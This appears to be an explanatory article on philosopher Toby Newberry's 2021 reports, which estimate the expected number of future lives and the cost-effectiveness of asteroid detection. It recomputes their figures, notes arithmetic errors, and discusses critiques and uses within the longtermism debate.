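# Toby Newberry: career and research on the long-term future

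## Who is Toby Newberry, and what does the public record show?

Toby Newberry is a philosopher who worked at two Oxford research institutes in the early 2020s, first the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and then the Global Priorities Institute (GPI). Almost all the work under Newberry's name dates from 2021. That year, Newberry estimated how many people may live in the future, calculated what the search for dangerous asteroids has been worth, and wrote a paper with the philosopher Toby Ord on how to act when unsure which moral theory is right.

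The estimate of future lives has had the most prominent outlet. It is listed as background reading under *Supplementary Materials* on the website for *What We Owe the Future*, a 2022 book by William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher. The headline figure there is that humanity can expect at least 100 trillion future lives even if it never leaves Earth. The list doesn't name the report's author, so readers can easily see the number without learning that it is Newberry's.

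Newberry's work on future lives and on asteroids belongs to the debate over longtermism. MacAskill defines longtermism as the view that positively influencing the long-term future is "a key moral priority ..." (quoted in The Earthbound Report's *What we owe the future by William MacAskill*, 2022). The Global Priorities Institute (GPI), reviewing its own work for 2020–21, made the stronger claim that the most cost-effective ways to do good are those that influence the very far future, thousands or even millions of years from now. Someone who treats the far future as one priority among several could accept MacAskill's view and reject GPI's. A large number of future lives supports both views, but only if people alive now can predictably influence that future. Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, offers the search for asteroids as a case where they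 can.

The calculations use expected value, which is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Newberry's example is an impact that would kill about 2 billion people, where early warning gives an even chance of preventing the deaths. The warning saves 1 billion lives in expectation, although it would actually save either 2 billion or none. When there is no record of past frequencies to supply a probability, the calculations have to use a person's credence, which is their degree of belief in a claim, from 0 to 1. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, apply credences to ethics as well as to facts. In their main example, a diner deciding whether to eat a pork pie has a credence of 0.4 in a theory on which only human welfare counts, and divides the other 0.6 among three theories that forbid eating it.

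### Two Oxford institutes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a history by one of its long-serving researchers, describes a group of philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists whom Bostrom tried to shield from ordinary academic pressures while they studied large questions about human civilisation. By Sandberg's account, FHI created the Research Scholars Programme because applicants for its posts tended to have narrow interests and little wish to connect their research with anyone else's. In 2018 it began to take on promising young researchers for two years at a time, under Owen Cotton-Barratt, to learn from the institute and contribute to its work. FHI started a separate scholarship scheme for doctoral students in the same year, so being a Research Scholar does not by itself imply enrolment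 for a degree.

Scholars went on to such different things that the programme is a poor guide to what any one of them did next. Ten left in the first departing group, and eight of them let the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) announce their plans in its *Next steps for departing research scholars*. Newberry is not among the eight. Three took or kept jobs at FHI, in AI safety, in biotechnology and in running the programme. Carina Prunkl moved to a postdoctoral fellowship at Oxford's new Institute for Ethics in AI, and Ozzie Gooen had a $200,000 grant to run a research organisation. The others headed for a policy research centre, a doctorate and a master's degree in economics. The nearest parallel to Newberry may be Fin Moorhouse, who also worked with Ord as an FHI research scholar and then joined the research side of Longview, according to its staff profile *Fin Moorhouse*.

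GPI was younger and closer to a conventional academic department. Its director, Greaves, writes in *Global Priorities Institute Annual Report 2018-19* that it formally started in early 2018 and that its purpose is rigorous research, in philosophy and economics, on how someone with a given amount of resources can do the most good. Longtermism became its main focus almost immediately. By late 2021 GPI had 15 full-time researchers and shared a building, Trajan House, with FHI.

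GPI named its honours in economics after Tony Atkinson and those in philosophy after Derek Parfit, the Oxford moral philosopher who wrote on what people owe to future generations. GPI has closed, but the annual lecture it set up in Parfit's memory continues, and the University of Oxford's *The Parfit Memorial Lectures* lists the Uehiro Oxford Institute as its present host. "Parfit Scholar" was a title for early-career philosophers. An Oxford profile of one of them, Elliott Thornley, describes a doctoral student writing a thesis on population axiology, the theory of how to rank outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. GPI also reported awarding one doctoral scholarship in philosophy and one in economics during 2020–21, without naming the winners. Newberry may also have held the title as a doctoral student, but no record of Newberry's title mentions a thesis or a degree.

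FHI closed on 16 April 2024 and the Global Priorities Institute at the end of July 2025. Sandberg writes that Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's fundraising and hiring from 2020, that junior researchers gradually left as a result, and that the faculty announced in late 2023 that it would not renew the remaining contracts. Sandberg warned readers that the history would not be unbiased, and its complaint of "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy" is one side's account of a dispute. *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025), a chapter on FHI, gives the same date for the institute's closure and describes a website cut down to a landing page and a four-paragraph statement.

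### The dated record

The earliest firm date for Newberry is spring 2021. The asteroid report has May 2021 on its cover and "April 2021 - Working draft" at the foot of its pages. GPI published it as its first technical report of that year and *How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry, 2021) as its second. For both, which are two of the three reports, GPI lists Newberry at FHI, Bostrom's neighbouring institute.

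FHI published the paper with Ord in its own series, also in 2021. The title page lists the Research Scholars Programme and the Macrostrategy Research Group, in that order, beneath the two authors' names, so Newberry was presumably in the first and Ord in the second. The recommended citation on the same page misspells Newberry's surname as "Newbery", which may affect searches for the paper by author.

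By December 2021 Newberry had become a "Parfit Scholar at the Global Priorities Institute", according to *Research notes for "Global priorities research"* (Newberry, 2021), a one-page record that accompanies an article for Giving What We Can. If the two positions did not overlap, Newberry moved between May and December. The move fits Sandberg's account of junior researchers leaving FHI during the freeze, but nobody has published a reason for it, and a two-year place would have ended anyway.

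The last dated record of Newberry is a copy of an Internet Archive capture, from 23 June 2022, of the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) staff page, *Our team*. It lists Newberry and Thornley as Parfit Scholars, alongside three Atkinson Scholars. The copy is on a website with no evident link to GPI, so it would be weak evidence on its own, but its entry for Newberry agrees with the note from six months earlier.

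None of these documents states where Newberry studied or for what degree, and none lists a position after June 2022. Newberry's contact address in the asteroid report belongs to Oxford's philosophy faculty, but this doesn't show that Newberry studied there, because FHI was part of that faculty and its employees were not necessarily students.

### A co-author and five commentators

In the asteroid report, Newberry thanks Joao Fabiano for help with fact-checking, and MacAskill, Ord, Sandberg, Carl Shulman and Matthew van der Merwe for comments on an earlier version. Shulman and van der Merwe were researchers with ties to FHI. The five commenters' feedback doesn't imply that they endorsed the report's figures. In the same note, Newberry calls the report a working draft and accepts full responsibility for errors.

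These readers were not outside referees either. Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) supplies the main probabilities of impact in Newberry's calculation. The 2022 staff page lists MacAskill as both a senior research fellow at GPI and chair of its advisory board, and he later used the companion report on future lives for the book's website. Such readers know the material well and can catch a wrong number, but they are less likely than a sceptic to question the premise that saving future lives is worth money in the way that saving present lives is.

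Newberry's connection with Ord went beyond comments on a draft, since they wrote the paper on moral uncertainty together. They credit Bostrom with suggesting its central idea in 2006 and developing it with Ord, and describe their paper as the first to set the idea down in a formal context. They do not say who wrote which part. In a footnote, they thank Cotton-Barratt, who had led the programme Newberry was on, for one of the points against a rival theory. The European Research Council helped fund the project behind the paper, probably through the €2 million grant for work on uncertainty and precaution that Sandberg lists among FHI's income.

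### The article on global priorities research

In December 2021, Newberry wrote an article for Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to effective charities. The article introduces general readers to GPI's field, the attempt to work out from evidence and reasoning which ways of improving the world do the most good. Thornley, John Mori, Michael Townsend, Luke Freeman and Julian Hazell reviewed it.

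Giving What We Can's *Global priorities research* argues that problems differ greatly in how much good a given sum can do, so mistakes in ranking them are expensive. Better research would let donors shift money from causes whose impact they overestimate to causes whose impact they underestimate.

The strength of this argument depends on how much causes differ. Suppose a donor must choose between two causes, one of which does ten times as much good per pound as the other, and has no idea which is which. Choosing at random yields 5.5 units of good per pound in expectation, the average of 10 and 1, while choosing correctly yields 10. The donor could therefore spend up to 45% of the budget on finding out which cause is better and still do no worse than by choosing at random. If the better cause were only 10% better, it would be worth spending less than 5%. Newberry values asteroid detection in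 a similar way, by asking what someone should be willing to pay to learn the result of the search.

The calculation's weak point is its assumption that the research gives the right answer. Newberry thinks the argument is especially plausible for broad interventions, such as promoting peace or improving how institutions make decisions, whose benefits come largely through ripple effects that nobody can foresee in detail. Better estimates would be valuable because such work may do a great deal of good and its effects are particularly hard to estimate, but that difficulty also makes better estimates harder to get. Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at GPI, addressed this worry in *Maximal cluelessness*, arguing that many of the rankings effective altruists propose are hard to reconcile with reasonable assumptions about acting rationally under uncertainty. In its plans for 2022, the institute listed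 among the most common objections to longtermism the claim that people are too clueless about the far future for the enterprise to be tractable, and it proposed a project on long-term forecasting partly in reply.

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which supplied the graph in Newberry's article, still recommends such research to people who are well suited to it. But it now warns in *Research into global priorities* that its review of the career is out of date, because the field has changed considerably and some of the organisations it highlighted have closed.

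## How did Newberry estimate the number of future lives?

In May 2021 Newberry gave two estimates. The first is at least 100 trillion future lives if humanity stays on Earth, about a thousand times the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived. The second, which allows for the chance that humanity settles space, is about 10³⁰ lives. Newberry regards the first estimate as robust and the second as "somewhat more speculative".

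Both estimates count "human-life-equivalents", a unit that lets Newberry include humanity's successors, who may no longer be biologically human. Using this unit means assuming that a successor's moral weight can be converted into a number of human lives, even billions of years from now. Newberry states this assumption but doesn't defend it, and doesn't ask whether the lives would be good.

Newberry found no serious earlier attempt to estimate the expected number of future lives. The closest was in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which estimated that at least 10³⁵ human lives could exist, or at least 10⁵⁸ if minds can run on computers. Those figures describe what is physically possible, whereas an expected value also has to account for the chance that such a future never happens. Bostrom also deliberately chose low inputs, such as a billion lives per century for each star system,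 far fewer than the number of people on Earth now.

### From Earth to the affectable universe

Newberry considers four scenarios for how far humanity eventually spreads: Earth, the Solar System, the Milky Way, and the "affectable universe", meaning every galaxy that people could in principle still influence. For each scenario, Newberry multiplies the number of centuries humanity would last by the number of lives the region could support per century, called its carrying capacity. Readers supply their own credence in each scenario, and the credences add up to 1. The expected number of lives is the sum of the four totals, each weighted by its credence. Because the inputs are uncertain, Newberry built a Monte Carlo model, which picks a random value for each input from a range, calculates the total, and repeats this many times to find the average.

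To estimate the number of future lives on Earth, Newberry first asks how long humanity would last if it faced only natural risks. In a 2019 paper, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall inferred from the age of the human species that the natural risk of extinction is probably below 1 in 87,000 per year, because humans would have been unlikely to survive this long if it were much higher. A risk that low gives humanity at least 87,000 more years in expectation. Mammal species typically last between 1 and 10 million years, and mass extinctions happen once every 30 to 100 million years. Newberry settles on 1 million years, a figure from Ord's *The Precipice*.

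The United Nations projected a population of about 11 billion in 2100, and Newberry assumes 11 billion lives in every century after that. This treats a lifetime as 100 years; shorter lifetimes would fit more people into each century. Ten thousand centuries at that rate come to 110 trillion lives. The "at least" in the headline is a little too strong, because Newberry's table also has a row based on the 87,000-year figure, which totals only 10 trillion.

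Human-made dangers could end humanity before the million years are up. Newberry cites estimates of between 1% and 20% for the risk of extinction in the next hundred years, but argues that such risks affect the average less than one might expect. Early extinction would take away at most a million years, while humanity could gain hundreds of millions if it learns to protect itself, perhaps lasting until Earth becomes uninhabitable in about a billion years. Suppose there is a 50% chance of extinction very soon, a 49% chance of lasting a million years and a 1% chance of lasting a billion. Early extinction is the most likely outcome, yet the expected lifespan is about 10.5 million years, ten times Newberry's figure, though nearly all of that total comes from the 1% chance.

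Newberry's estimate for the Solar System assumes that energy limits how many people can live there. The Sun puts out about two billion times as much power as reaches Earth, so if Earth supports 11 billion lives per century, the whole system could support about 2 × 10¹⁹ lives per century. For duration, Newberry takes a million years as the minimum and the Sun's remaining five billion as the maximum, treats every length in between as equally likely, and gets an average of 2.5 billion years, or 25 million centuries. The product is 5 × 10²⁶ lives, which Newberry rounds to 10²⁷. If full settlement had only a one-in-a-million chance, the expected number of lives would still be about 10²¹.

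Treating every length as equally likely is less neutral than it sounds, because it implies a 98% chance that humanity lasts more than 100 million years if it settles the Solar System. Still, the result doesn't depend much on this choice. Spreading the probability evenly over orders of magnitude would lower the average to about 590 million years, roughly a quarter of Newberry's figure.

In the larger scenarios, Newberry scales up the estimate by the number of stars and then by the number of galaxies, and assumes humanity could last until new stars stop forming, in about ten trillion years. The average of that range is five trillion years, which Newberry halves to allow for vacuum collapse, a hypothetical event in which space itself would change state and destroy everything in it.

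| How far humanity spreads | Centuries | Lives per century | Newberry's total | Total recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10⁴ | 1.1 × 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ |
| Solar System | 2.5 × 10⁷ | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Milky Way | 2.5 × 10¹⁰ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁵ | 5 × 10⁴⁰ |
| Affectable universe | 5 × 10¹¹ | 10³⁵ | 10⁴⁶ | 2 × 10⁵⁰ |

### Digital persons

All these totals are for biological lives. To account for possible digital persons, successors who matter morally and run on computers, Newberry applies a multiplier to every scenario. If a fraction *f* of humanity's resources goes to digital persons, and the same resources support *e* times as many digital persons as biological people, the total is multiplied by (1 − *f*) + *f* × *e*. If 1% of resources went to digital persons and *e* were 10,000, there would be about 100 times as many lives.

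An efficiency of 10,000 is close to what Newberry's own figures imply for Earth. Newberry assumes that a digital person would need about 20 watts, as a human brain does, and that 1% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power digital people. That would support about 140 trillion of them at once. Bostrom's two totals differ by a factor of 10²³, but Newberry warns against using that factor to convert between digital and biological lives.

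Newberry cited two surveys of AI researchers to show that digital persons deserve some credence. In one from 2016, more than 300 machine learning experts gave, on average, a 50% chance that AI could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2061. In the other, from 2014, which Müller and Bostrom (2025) reposted as *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, the median respondent gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. In that survey, 16.5% of respondents named no year by which they would be 90% sure. Forecasts still differ by decades. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, people with strong forecasting records give 2047 as their median year for artificial general intelligence, while Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI to surpass the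 best human AI researchers in 2027.

As Newberry acknowledges, a machine that can do any job is not necessarily a person whose life counts. The surveys don't cover this, so the case for digital persons rests on the lack of a compelling reason to think they are impossible.

### Errors in the arithmetic

The Milky Way estimate contains a large arithmetic error. Multiplying the Solar System's 2 × 10¹⁹ lives per century by the galaxy's 10¹¹ stars gives 2 × 10³⁰, but Newberry has 10²⁵ and carries that figure over to the affectable universe. For the digital figures, Newberry correctly multiplies 10²³ by 10¹¹ to get 10³⁴. The error makes the biological totals about 200,000 times too small, so it doesn't undermine either headline claim.

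Newberry's worked example may overstate the number of future lives. In it, "an extremely conservative reader" gives no credence to settling the galaxy, a 1 in 10,000 credence to settling the Solar System, and a trillionth of future resources to digital persons with an efficiency of 10⁹. Newberry estimates that a settled Solar System would hold 10²⁷ lives, so this reader should expect about 10²³. Digital persons barely change the total, since they multiply it by only 1.001. Yet Newberry reports 10²⁸ lives for this reader, which is more than the estimate would be if settlement of the Solar System were certain.

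The Monte Carlo method might account for some of the gap, which is a factor of 100,000. When an input could be very large, a few enormous draws pull its average well above its middle value, so multiplying middle values gives too low an answer. To explain the whole gap, a single input with a lognormal distribution (a bell curve over orders of magnitude) would need a 90% range spanning nearly seven orders of magnitude. Duration can't explain the gap, since five billion years is only twice the average. Newberry's report links to the model but doesn't print the ranges it uses, so 10²³ is the safer reading of the example.

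The 10³⁰ figure is also hard to trace because Newberry doesn't give the credences behind it. It looks low by the report's own standards. Newberry argues that people should give settling the affectable universe more than a one-in-a-billion credence, and even that credence would by itself add about 10³⁷ lives to the estimate, using Newberry's uncorrected total.

The paper also has smaller inconsistencies. Newberry expects a civilisation in the Milky Way to last 2.5 trillion years, then gives the same duration as 50 trillion in the next scenario. The paper puts the number of galaxies in the affectable universe at 20 billion in one place and 8 billion in another. It gives the sunlight reaching Earth as 1,730 terawatts in the text and 170,000 in a footnote, where Newberry also divides by 12 watts per person instead of 20. Only the Earth calculation is unaffected by the paper's errors. Newberry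 did warn readers that the paper was a working draft and "likely contains errors".

### The Doomsday Argument

The physicist Brandon Carter's Doomsday Argument challenges all four scenarios. It starts with everyone who will ever live, lined up in order of birth. About 100 billion people have been born so far. If the final total is 200 billion, a person picked at random has a 1 in 2 chance of being among the first 100 billion; if it is 100 trillion, the chance is 1 in 1,000. Someone who first thought the two totals equally likely should therefore favour the smaller one by 500 to 1 after learning their own place in the line.

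Newberry first replies that philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning works. According to a rival principle, the Self-Indication Assumption, people should reason as if they had been picked at random from everyone who might have existed. A future with 500 times as many people then starts out 500 times as likely to include you, which exactly cancels the shift towards the smaller total.

Newberry also points out that the Doomsday Argument implies an infinite expected number of people. Under the argument, the chance that the total is at least *k* times the number born so far is 1/*k*, and a distribution of that shape has an infinite average. But the average is infinite only if the total has no upper limit, and Newberry's own scenarios all have one, which weakens this reply. With a limit of 100 trillion people, the expected total is under 1 trillion, and with a limit of 10⁴⁵ it is still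 only about 8 trillion.

Finally, Newberry says that the argument only gives a starting point for people with no other evidence, and that there is plenty, such as how long species last. But the 500-to-1 shift applies to whatever someone believed beforehand, including beliefs based on fossils and asteroids. Newberry's case against the argument therefore depends mostly on the Self-Indication Assumption, which is disputed, and Newberry does not settle the dispute.

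### Risk that returns every century

David Thorstad disputed Newberry's figures in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023). Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill had already used the figures to argue for longtermism, and Thorstad recalculated them assuming that humanity faces some risk of extinction in every century.

If the risk is a constant *r* per century, humanity can expect (1 − *r*)/*r* more centuries. A 1% risk gives 99 expected centuries. With 10 billion lives per century, the Earth-bound future would then hold about 1 trillion lives instead of 100 trillion. A 20% risk gives 4 expected centuries and 40 billion lives. Newberry's million years would require a constant risk of about 1 in 10,000 per century, which is 100 to 2,000 times lower than the estimates Newberry cites for the next hundred years.

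The estimates for the space scenarios shrink much more. At a risk of 1% per century, Thorstad's figure for the Solar System falls from 10²⁷ to 10²¹ lives. Even the lower figure is generous, because it is based on a Solar System that is full from the start, while Newberry allows that settlement might take hundreds of thousands of years. At the same risk, the chance of surviving for 100,000 years is about 1 in 23,000.

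Thorstad also objects to using carrying capacity to predict population. Birth rates in most rich countries have been below replacement for decades, and the rest of the world is heading the same way. He cites a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born, even with no extinction risk. Newberry's steady 11 billion would then be close to a peak, followed by a long decline. Newer technology or high-fertility groups might reverse the trend, but Thorstad notes that washing machines, fertility treatment and shorter working hours haven't, and that birth rates are falling in high-fertility groups too. He makes an exception for digital minds, since people could design them to multiply.

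Newberry's estimate can hold up despite recurring risk if that risk falls. The time of perils hypothesis is that danger is high now but will soon drop and stay low. The expected number of future lives then depends heavily on how long the dangerous period lasts. Suppose the risk is 20% per century at first and 1 in 10,000 afterwards. If the dangerous period lasts two centuries, the expected future on Earth holds about 64 trillion lives, but if it lasts fifty centuries, only about 41 billion. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad doubts that the drop will come. He argues that if new technology makes the present dangerous, more powerful technology could make the future worse, and he finds hopes that humanity will grow wiser too vague to support such a steep drop. He does not address the possibility that advanced AI might end the danger.

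Chappell (2025) argues in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* that such doubts are not enough to rule out a very large estimate, because an expected value has to include every possibility that deserves some credence. If someone is 90% confident in a constant risk of 1% and gives humanity a 10% chance of lasting a million years, that 10% chance alone adds 10 trillion lives to the expected total, ten times as many as constant risk would give. A 1% chance of lasting a billion years would add 1,000 trillion and put the total well above Newberry's. Nick Beckstead, quoted in *Extinction risk and longtermism*, thinks it would be overconfident to call survival for a billion years either very likely or very unlikely.

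The expected number of future lives can also be large if the risk falls gradually. A reader of Chappell's post, tobycrisford, first objected that a vast future needs absurdly low risks later on, but withdrew the objection after working out that a gradual decline could be enough. Suppose the risk is 10% in the first century, 1% in the tenth and 0.1% in the hundredth, falling in inverse proportion to the number of centuries. Over the next million years humanity could then expect to last about 4,000 centuries, enough for some 40 trillion lives. Such a decline is reasonable to expect, because surviving for a long time is evidence that the risk was low. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord also prefers to let risks change over time and respond to what people do, rather than build a fixed rate into the calculation.

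Chappell is right that a best guess doesn't determine an expected value, so Thorstad's constant-risk tables show less than they seem to. But Chappell's reply works only for someone who already gives long survival a probability of 1% or 10%, and Chappell accepts that people may sincerely hold a far lower one. If a reader gives a 10% chance to humanity lasting a million years, and separately a 10% chance to the population holding at 11 billion, the chance of both is only 1%, which brings the contribution of Newberry's Earth scenario back down to about 1 trillion lives.

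## What did Newberry conclude about the value of detecting asteroids?

Newberry concluded that the search for dangerous asteroids has cost about $31,600 for each life it could be expected to save. If a large enough asteroid might wipe out humanity, the cost falls to about $18,000 per life, assuming humanity never leaves Earth. If humanity might one day fill the Solar System, each dollar saves about 500 million future lives in expectation.

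Newberry chose the search for asteroids as evidence that people can predictably affect the distant future because it is a real programme with a known budget and addresses a well-studied danger. Since the mid-1990s, scientists in the Spaceguard programmes have looked for near-Earth objects, the asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to Earth. They have tracked over 95% of near-Earth asteroids at least 1 km across and, very probably, all those at least 10 km across, about the size of the one that killed the dinosaurs.

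The report updates Jason Matheny's 2007 cost estimate for a hypothetical plan to detect and deflect threatening asteroids over the next century. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) restates his estimate as a $20 billion system that would halve a one-in-a-million chance of an extinction-level impact. With 100 trillion future lives at stake, that comes to $400 per life. Newberry uses newer estimates of the risk, studies actual searches, and leaves out the cost of deflection. Leaving it out matters little, because deflection is needed only if a search finds a threatening asteroid. Even if deflection cost $20 billion, a 1-in-5,000 chance of needing it would add only $4 million to the expected cost.

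### The formula and its two cases

Newberry's formula is:

Cost per life saved = cost / (*P* × *D* × *A*)

*P* is the probability that an asteroid of a given size hits Earth in the next century, leaving aside anything the search itself revealed. *D* is the expected number of lives lost in such an impact. *A* is the chance that early warning prevents the loss by letting people deflect the asteroid, evacuate or build shelters. Newberry uses $600 million for the cost.

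The catastrophic case covers asteroids between 1 and 10 km across. The record of past impacts suggests a 1 in 5,000 chance of one hitting Earth per century. In 1992 NASA estimated that such an impact could kill a quarter of the world's population, and Newberry takes that quarter to be 1.9 billion people. With *A* at 1 in 20, the search saves 19,000 lives in expectation, at about $31,600 each. The probability and death toll alone imply an average of 3,800 deaths a year from impacts, close to the estimate of about 3,000 quoted in *Detection of Near-Earth Asteroids* (2013), a short review by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy.

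In the extinction case, the asteroid is at least 10 km across and *P* is 1 in 1.5 million. Newberry assumes a 1% chance that the impact ends humanity, so *D* is 1% of the 10¹⁴ future lives in the Earth-bound estimate, or 10¹² lives. Using the same 1 in 20 figure, the search saves about 33,000 lives, at a cost of $18,000 each.

Counting everyone who might ever live on Earth makes little difference to the cost per life, because the expected loss is about 500 times larger than in the catastrophic case but the impact is 300 times less likely. Newberry presents the two cases as alternatives, but someone who accepts the extinction risk can add them together, since the same $600 million paid for both. The combined cost is about $11,500 per life.

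Newberry compares these results with two benchmarks: the roughly $9 million at which governments commonly value a statistical life, and the $3,500 it takes the most effective traditional charities to save one. The search costs far less per life than the government figure, but more than the charities in both Earth-bound cases. It looks better than the charities only in the Solar System case, which assumes 10²⁷ future lives instead of 10¹⁴ and makes the search many orders of magnitude more cost-effective.

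### Why finding nothing was still worth paying for

Spaceguard hasn't saved anyone from a large asteroid, because it has found none on course for Earth. The search was still valuable because nobody knew this when it began. In the catastrophic case, finding an incoming asteroid would have given a 1-in-20 chance of preventing 1.9 billion deaths, or 95 million lives saved in expectation. Finding none was worth roughly nothing. The chance of finding one was 1 in 5,000, so the search had an expected value of 19,000 lives.

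This is also why *P* has to leave out the search's own results. Using those results, Ord puts the remaining chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact over the next century at about 1 in 120,000. Putting that figure into the formula would make the past search look 24 times less valuable because it had succeeded. The search changed only what people knew about the asteroids, which were already on the same orbits. So Newberry's claim that these efforts have had "a robust and positive effect" on humanity's future is true in expectation but not of what actually happened.

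A bigger difficulty is that the more reliable estimate, for a catastrophic impact, counts only deaths within decades. Newberry calls it a robust lower bound, because scientists agree that an impact of that size would be devastating. The extinction estimate does concern the far future, but Newberry calls it only a tentative upper bound, because scientists don't agree that people would die out. A sceptic could accept the catastrophic estimate and still doubt that anyone can predictably help people a million years from now.

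### The 1% and the 1 in 20

Newberry doesn't derive the 1% chance of extinction. The impact that killed the dinosaurs wiped out about 75% of species, but humans live in a great variety of environments and have technology that might help them survive. Human history doesn't show whether people would survive such an impact, because Newberry's rate implies one every 150 million years and humans have existed for only a few hundred thousand. Baum (2022), of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, argues more broadly that humanity's long survival doesn't prove natural hazards are negligible, and thinks the risk may be significantly larger than earlier analyses found. The cost per life would fall to $1,800 if the chance of extinction were 10%, and would be $180,000 if it were 0.1%.

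Newberry treats the 1-in-20 chance of averting the damage as a placeholder and doesn't refine it, because nobody has ever averted an impact, so there is little evidence, and because a detailed discussion of deflection could be dangerous. A method for pushing an asteroid away from Earth might also push one towards it. Matheny assumed 50%, and AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* suggests the same figure. At 50%, Newberry's two results would drop to about $3,200 and $1,800 per life, so even without any settlement of space, the search would save lives for less money than the charities that save one for $3,500.

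In September 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres across, and shortened its orbit around a larger companion by about half an hour. This adds a little evidence that small asteroids can be deflected, but an asteroid 10 km across has more than 200,000 times the volume of Dimorphos. Newberry assumes that *A* is the same for a 1 km asteroid as for a 10 km one, but it is hard to see why it should be.

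### Mistakes in the estimates for future searches

Newberry also estimates the cost-effectiveness of finding the remaining asteroids, assuming this would cost a further $1.2 billion. The estimates are $75,000 per life in the catastrophic case and just under $1,800 in the extinction case. Both are far too low because Newberry leaves out factors that the estimates for past searches include.

| Search | Cost | *P* | *D* | Newberry's cost per life | With all factors |
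|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past, 1–10 km | $600 million | 1 in 5,000 | 1.9 billion | $31,600 | $31,600 |
| Past, 10 km or more | $600 million | 1 in 1.5 million | 10¹² | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| Future, 1–10 km | $1.2 billion | 1 in 120,000 | 1.9 billion | $75,000 | $1.5 million |
| Future, 10 km or more | $1.2 billion | 1 in 150 million | 10¹² | $1,800 | $3.6 million |

In the catastrophic case, the remaining risk is about 16,000 expected deaths over the century. Newberry divides the cost by all 16,000, which assumes that finding an asteroid always means stopping it. Including the 1 in 20 chance that detection leads to stopping the asteroid raises the cost to about $1.5 million per life.

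The extinction case has the same gap and also leaves out the 1%. Newberry multiplies all 10¹⁴ future lives by 1 in 150 million, describing this as the chance that an asteroid causes human extinction, but it is Ord's estimate of the chance that an asteroid of 10 km or more hits Earth at all. Together the two omissions make the result 2,000 times too low.

The $1,800 figure should have looked suspicious, because it implies that searching for any remaining giant asteroids, after astronomers had probably found them all, would be ten times as cost-effective as the original search. With the missing factors restored, the later search is 200 times less cost-effective than the original, which is much more plausible.

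More searching can still pass the government test, because both corrected figures are below $9 million. But it costs hundreds of times as much per life as the best charities, or about a thousand times as much in the extinction case. The catastrophic figure may be too low, because Newberry's inputs imply about 160 deaths a year, while Open Philanthropy cites a 2010 estimate by the US National Research Council that the remaining asteroid risk was equivalent to 91. Newberry expects detecting comets to be an even worse investment, since they pose about as much risk as the remaining asteroids but are very hard to detect when far from the Sun.

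Newberry gave the number of known near-Earth asteroids as about 20,000, and the European Space Agency announced the 40,000th in November 2025. Most of those found since the report are too small to count in either of Newberry's cases. An exception is 2022 AP7, which is probably more than a kilometre across. Newberry had noted that, if the best models were right, astronomers had already tracked every asteroid of that size.

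### Greaves and MacAskill's use of the figures

Greaves and MacAskill (2021) draw on both of Newberry's GPI reports in *The case for strong longtermism*. Strong longtermism is the view that the most important feature of what people do today is its effect on the far future. To test it, Greaves and MacAskill ask how much good $100 can do. Bednets that protect people from malaria save a life for about $4,000, so $100 spent on them saves 0.025 lives in the near future. For strong longtermism to be true, there must be some way of spending the $100 that does much more good than that for the far future.

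The 2019 draft of *The Case for Strong Longtermism* used a single figure of 10¹⁵ future people. The 2021 version reproduces six of Newberry's scenarios and uses three estimates: a main one of 10²⁴, a low one of 10¹⁸, and a "restricted" one of 10¹⁴, which is Newberry's figure for an Earth-bound future. Its table repeats Newberry's arithmetic error about the Milky Way, but the error is harmless because even the mistaken total is far above the main estimate.

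They take the 1% chance of extinction, the 5% chance of averting it and the $1.2 billion cost of further searching from the asteroid report. But they put the cost of the past search at $71 million up to 2012, instead of Newberry's $600 million. At $71 million, each $100 saved 0.05 lives on the restricted estimate, twice as many as bednets. At Newberry's cost, it would have saved about 0.006, roughly a quarter as many as bednets.

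The lower cost is probably the fairer figure for large asteroids. By 2012 the survey had found over 90% of those above 1 km, and in 2005 Congress had told NASA to look for asteroids down to 140 metres as well. Some of the later money was therefore presumably spent on smaller asteroids, which Newberry's estimate of the benefits leaves out. At $71 million, the cost per life saved would be only about $3,700 even in the catastrophic case.

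Greaves and MacAskill apply both of the factors that Newberry omitted, so the omissions do not affect their numbers for further searching. They find that $100 would add 300,000 lives on the main estimate, 0.3 on the low one and 0.00003 on the restricted one. Thornley's *Summary* of the paper expresses the same result as a reduction in extinction risk of 1 in 300 billion for the full $1.2 billion. Greaves and MacAskill conclude that further searching supports strong longtermism on the main and low estimates but not on the restricted one. If they had used Newberry's figure of $1,800 per life, further searching would have seemed more cost-effective than bednets even if humanity never left Earth. They don't mention the discrepancy where they cite the report.

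On the restricted estimate, strengthening health systems against pandemics also falls just short of bednets. Of their forward-looking examples, only work on the risks of advanced AI does better, and they say there is no hard quantitative evidence for it. Asteroid detection, the best-measured example, therefore depends most on a future beyond Earth.

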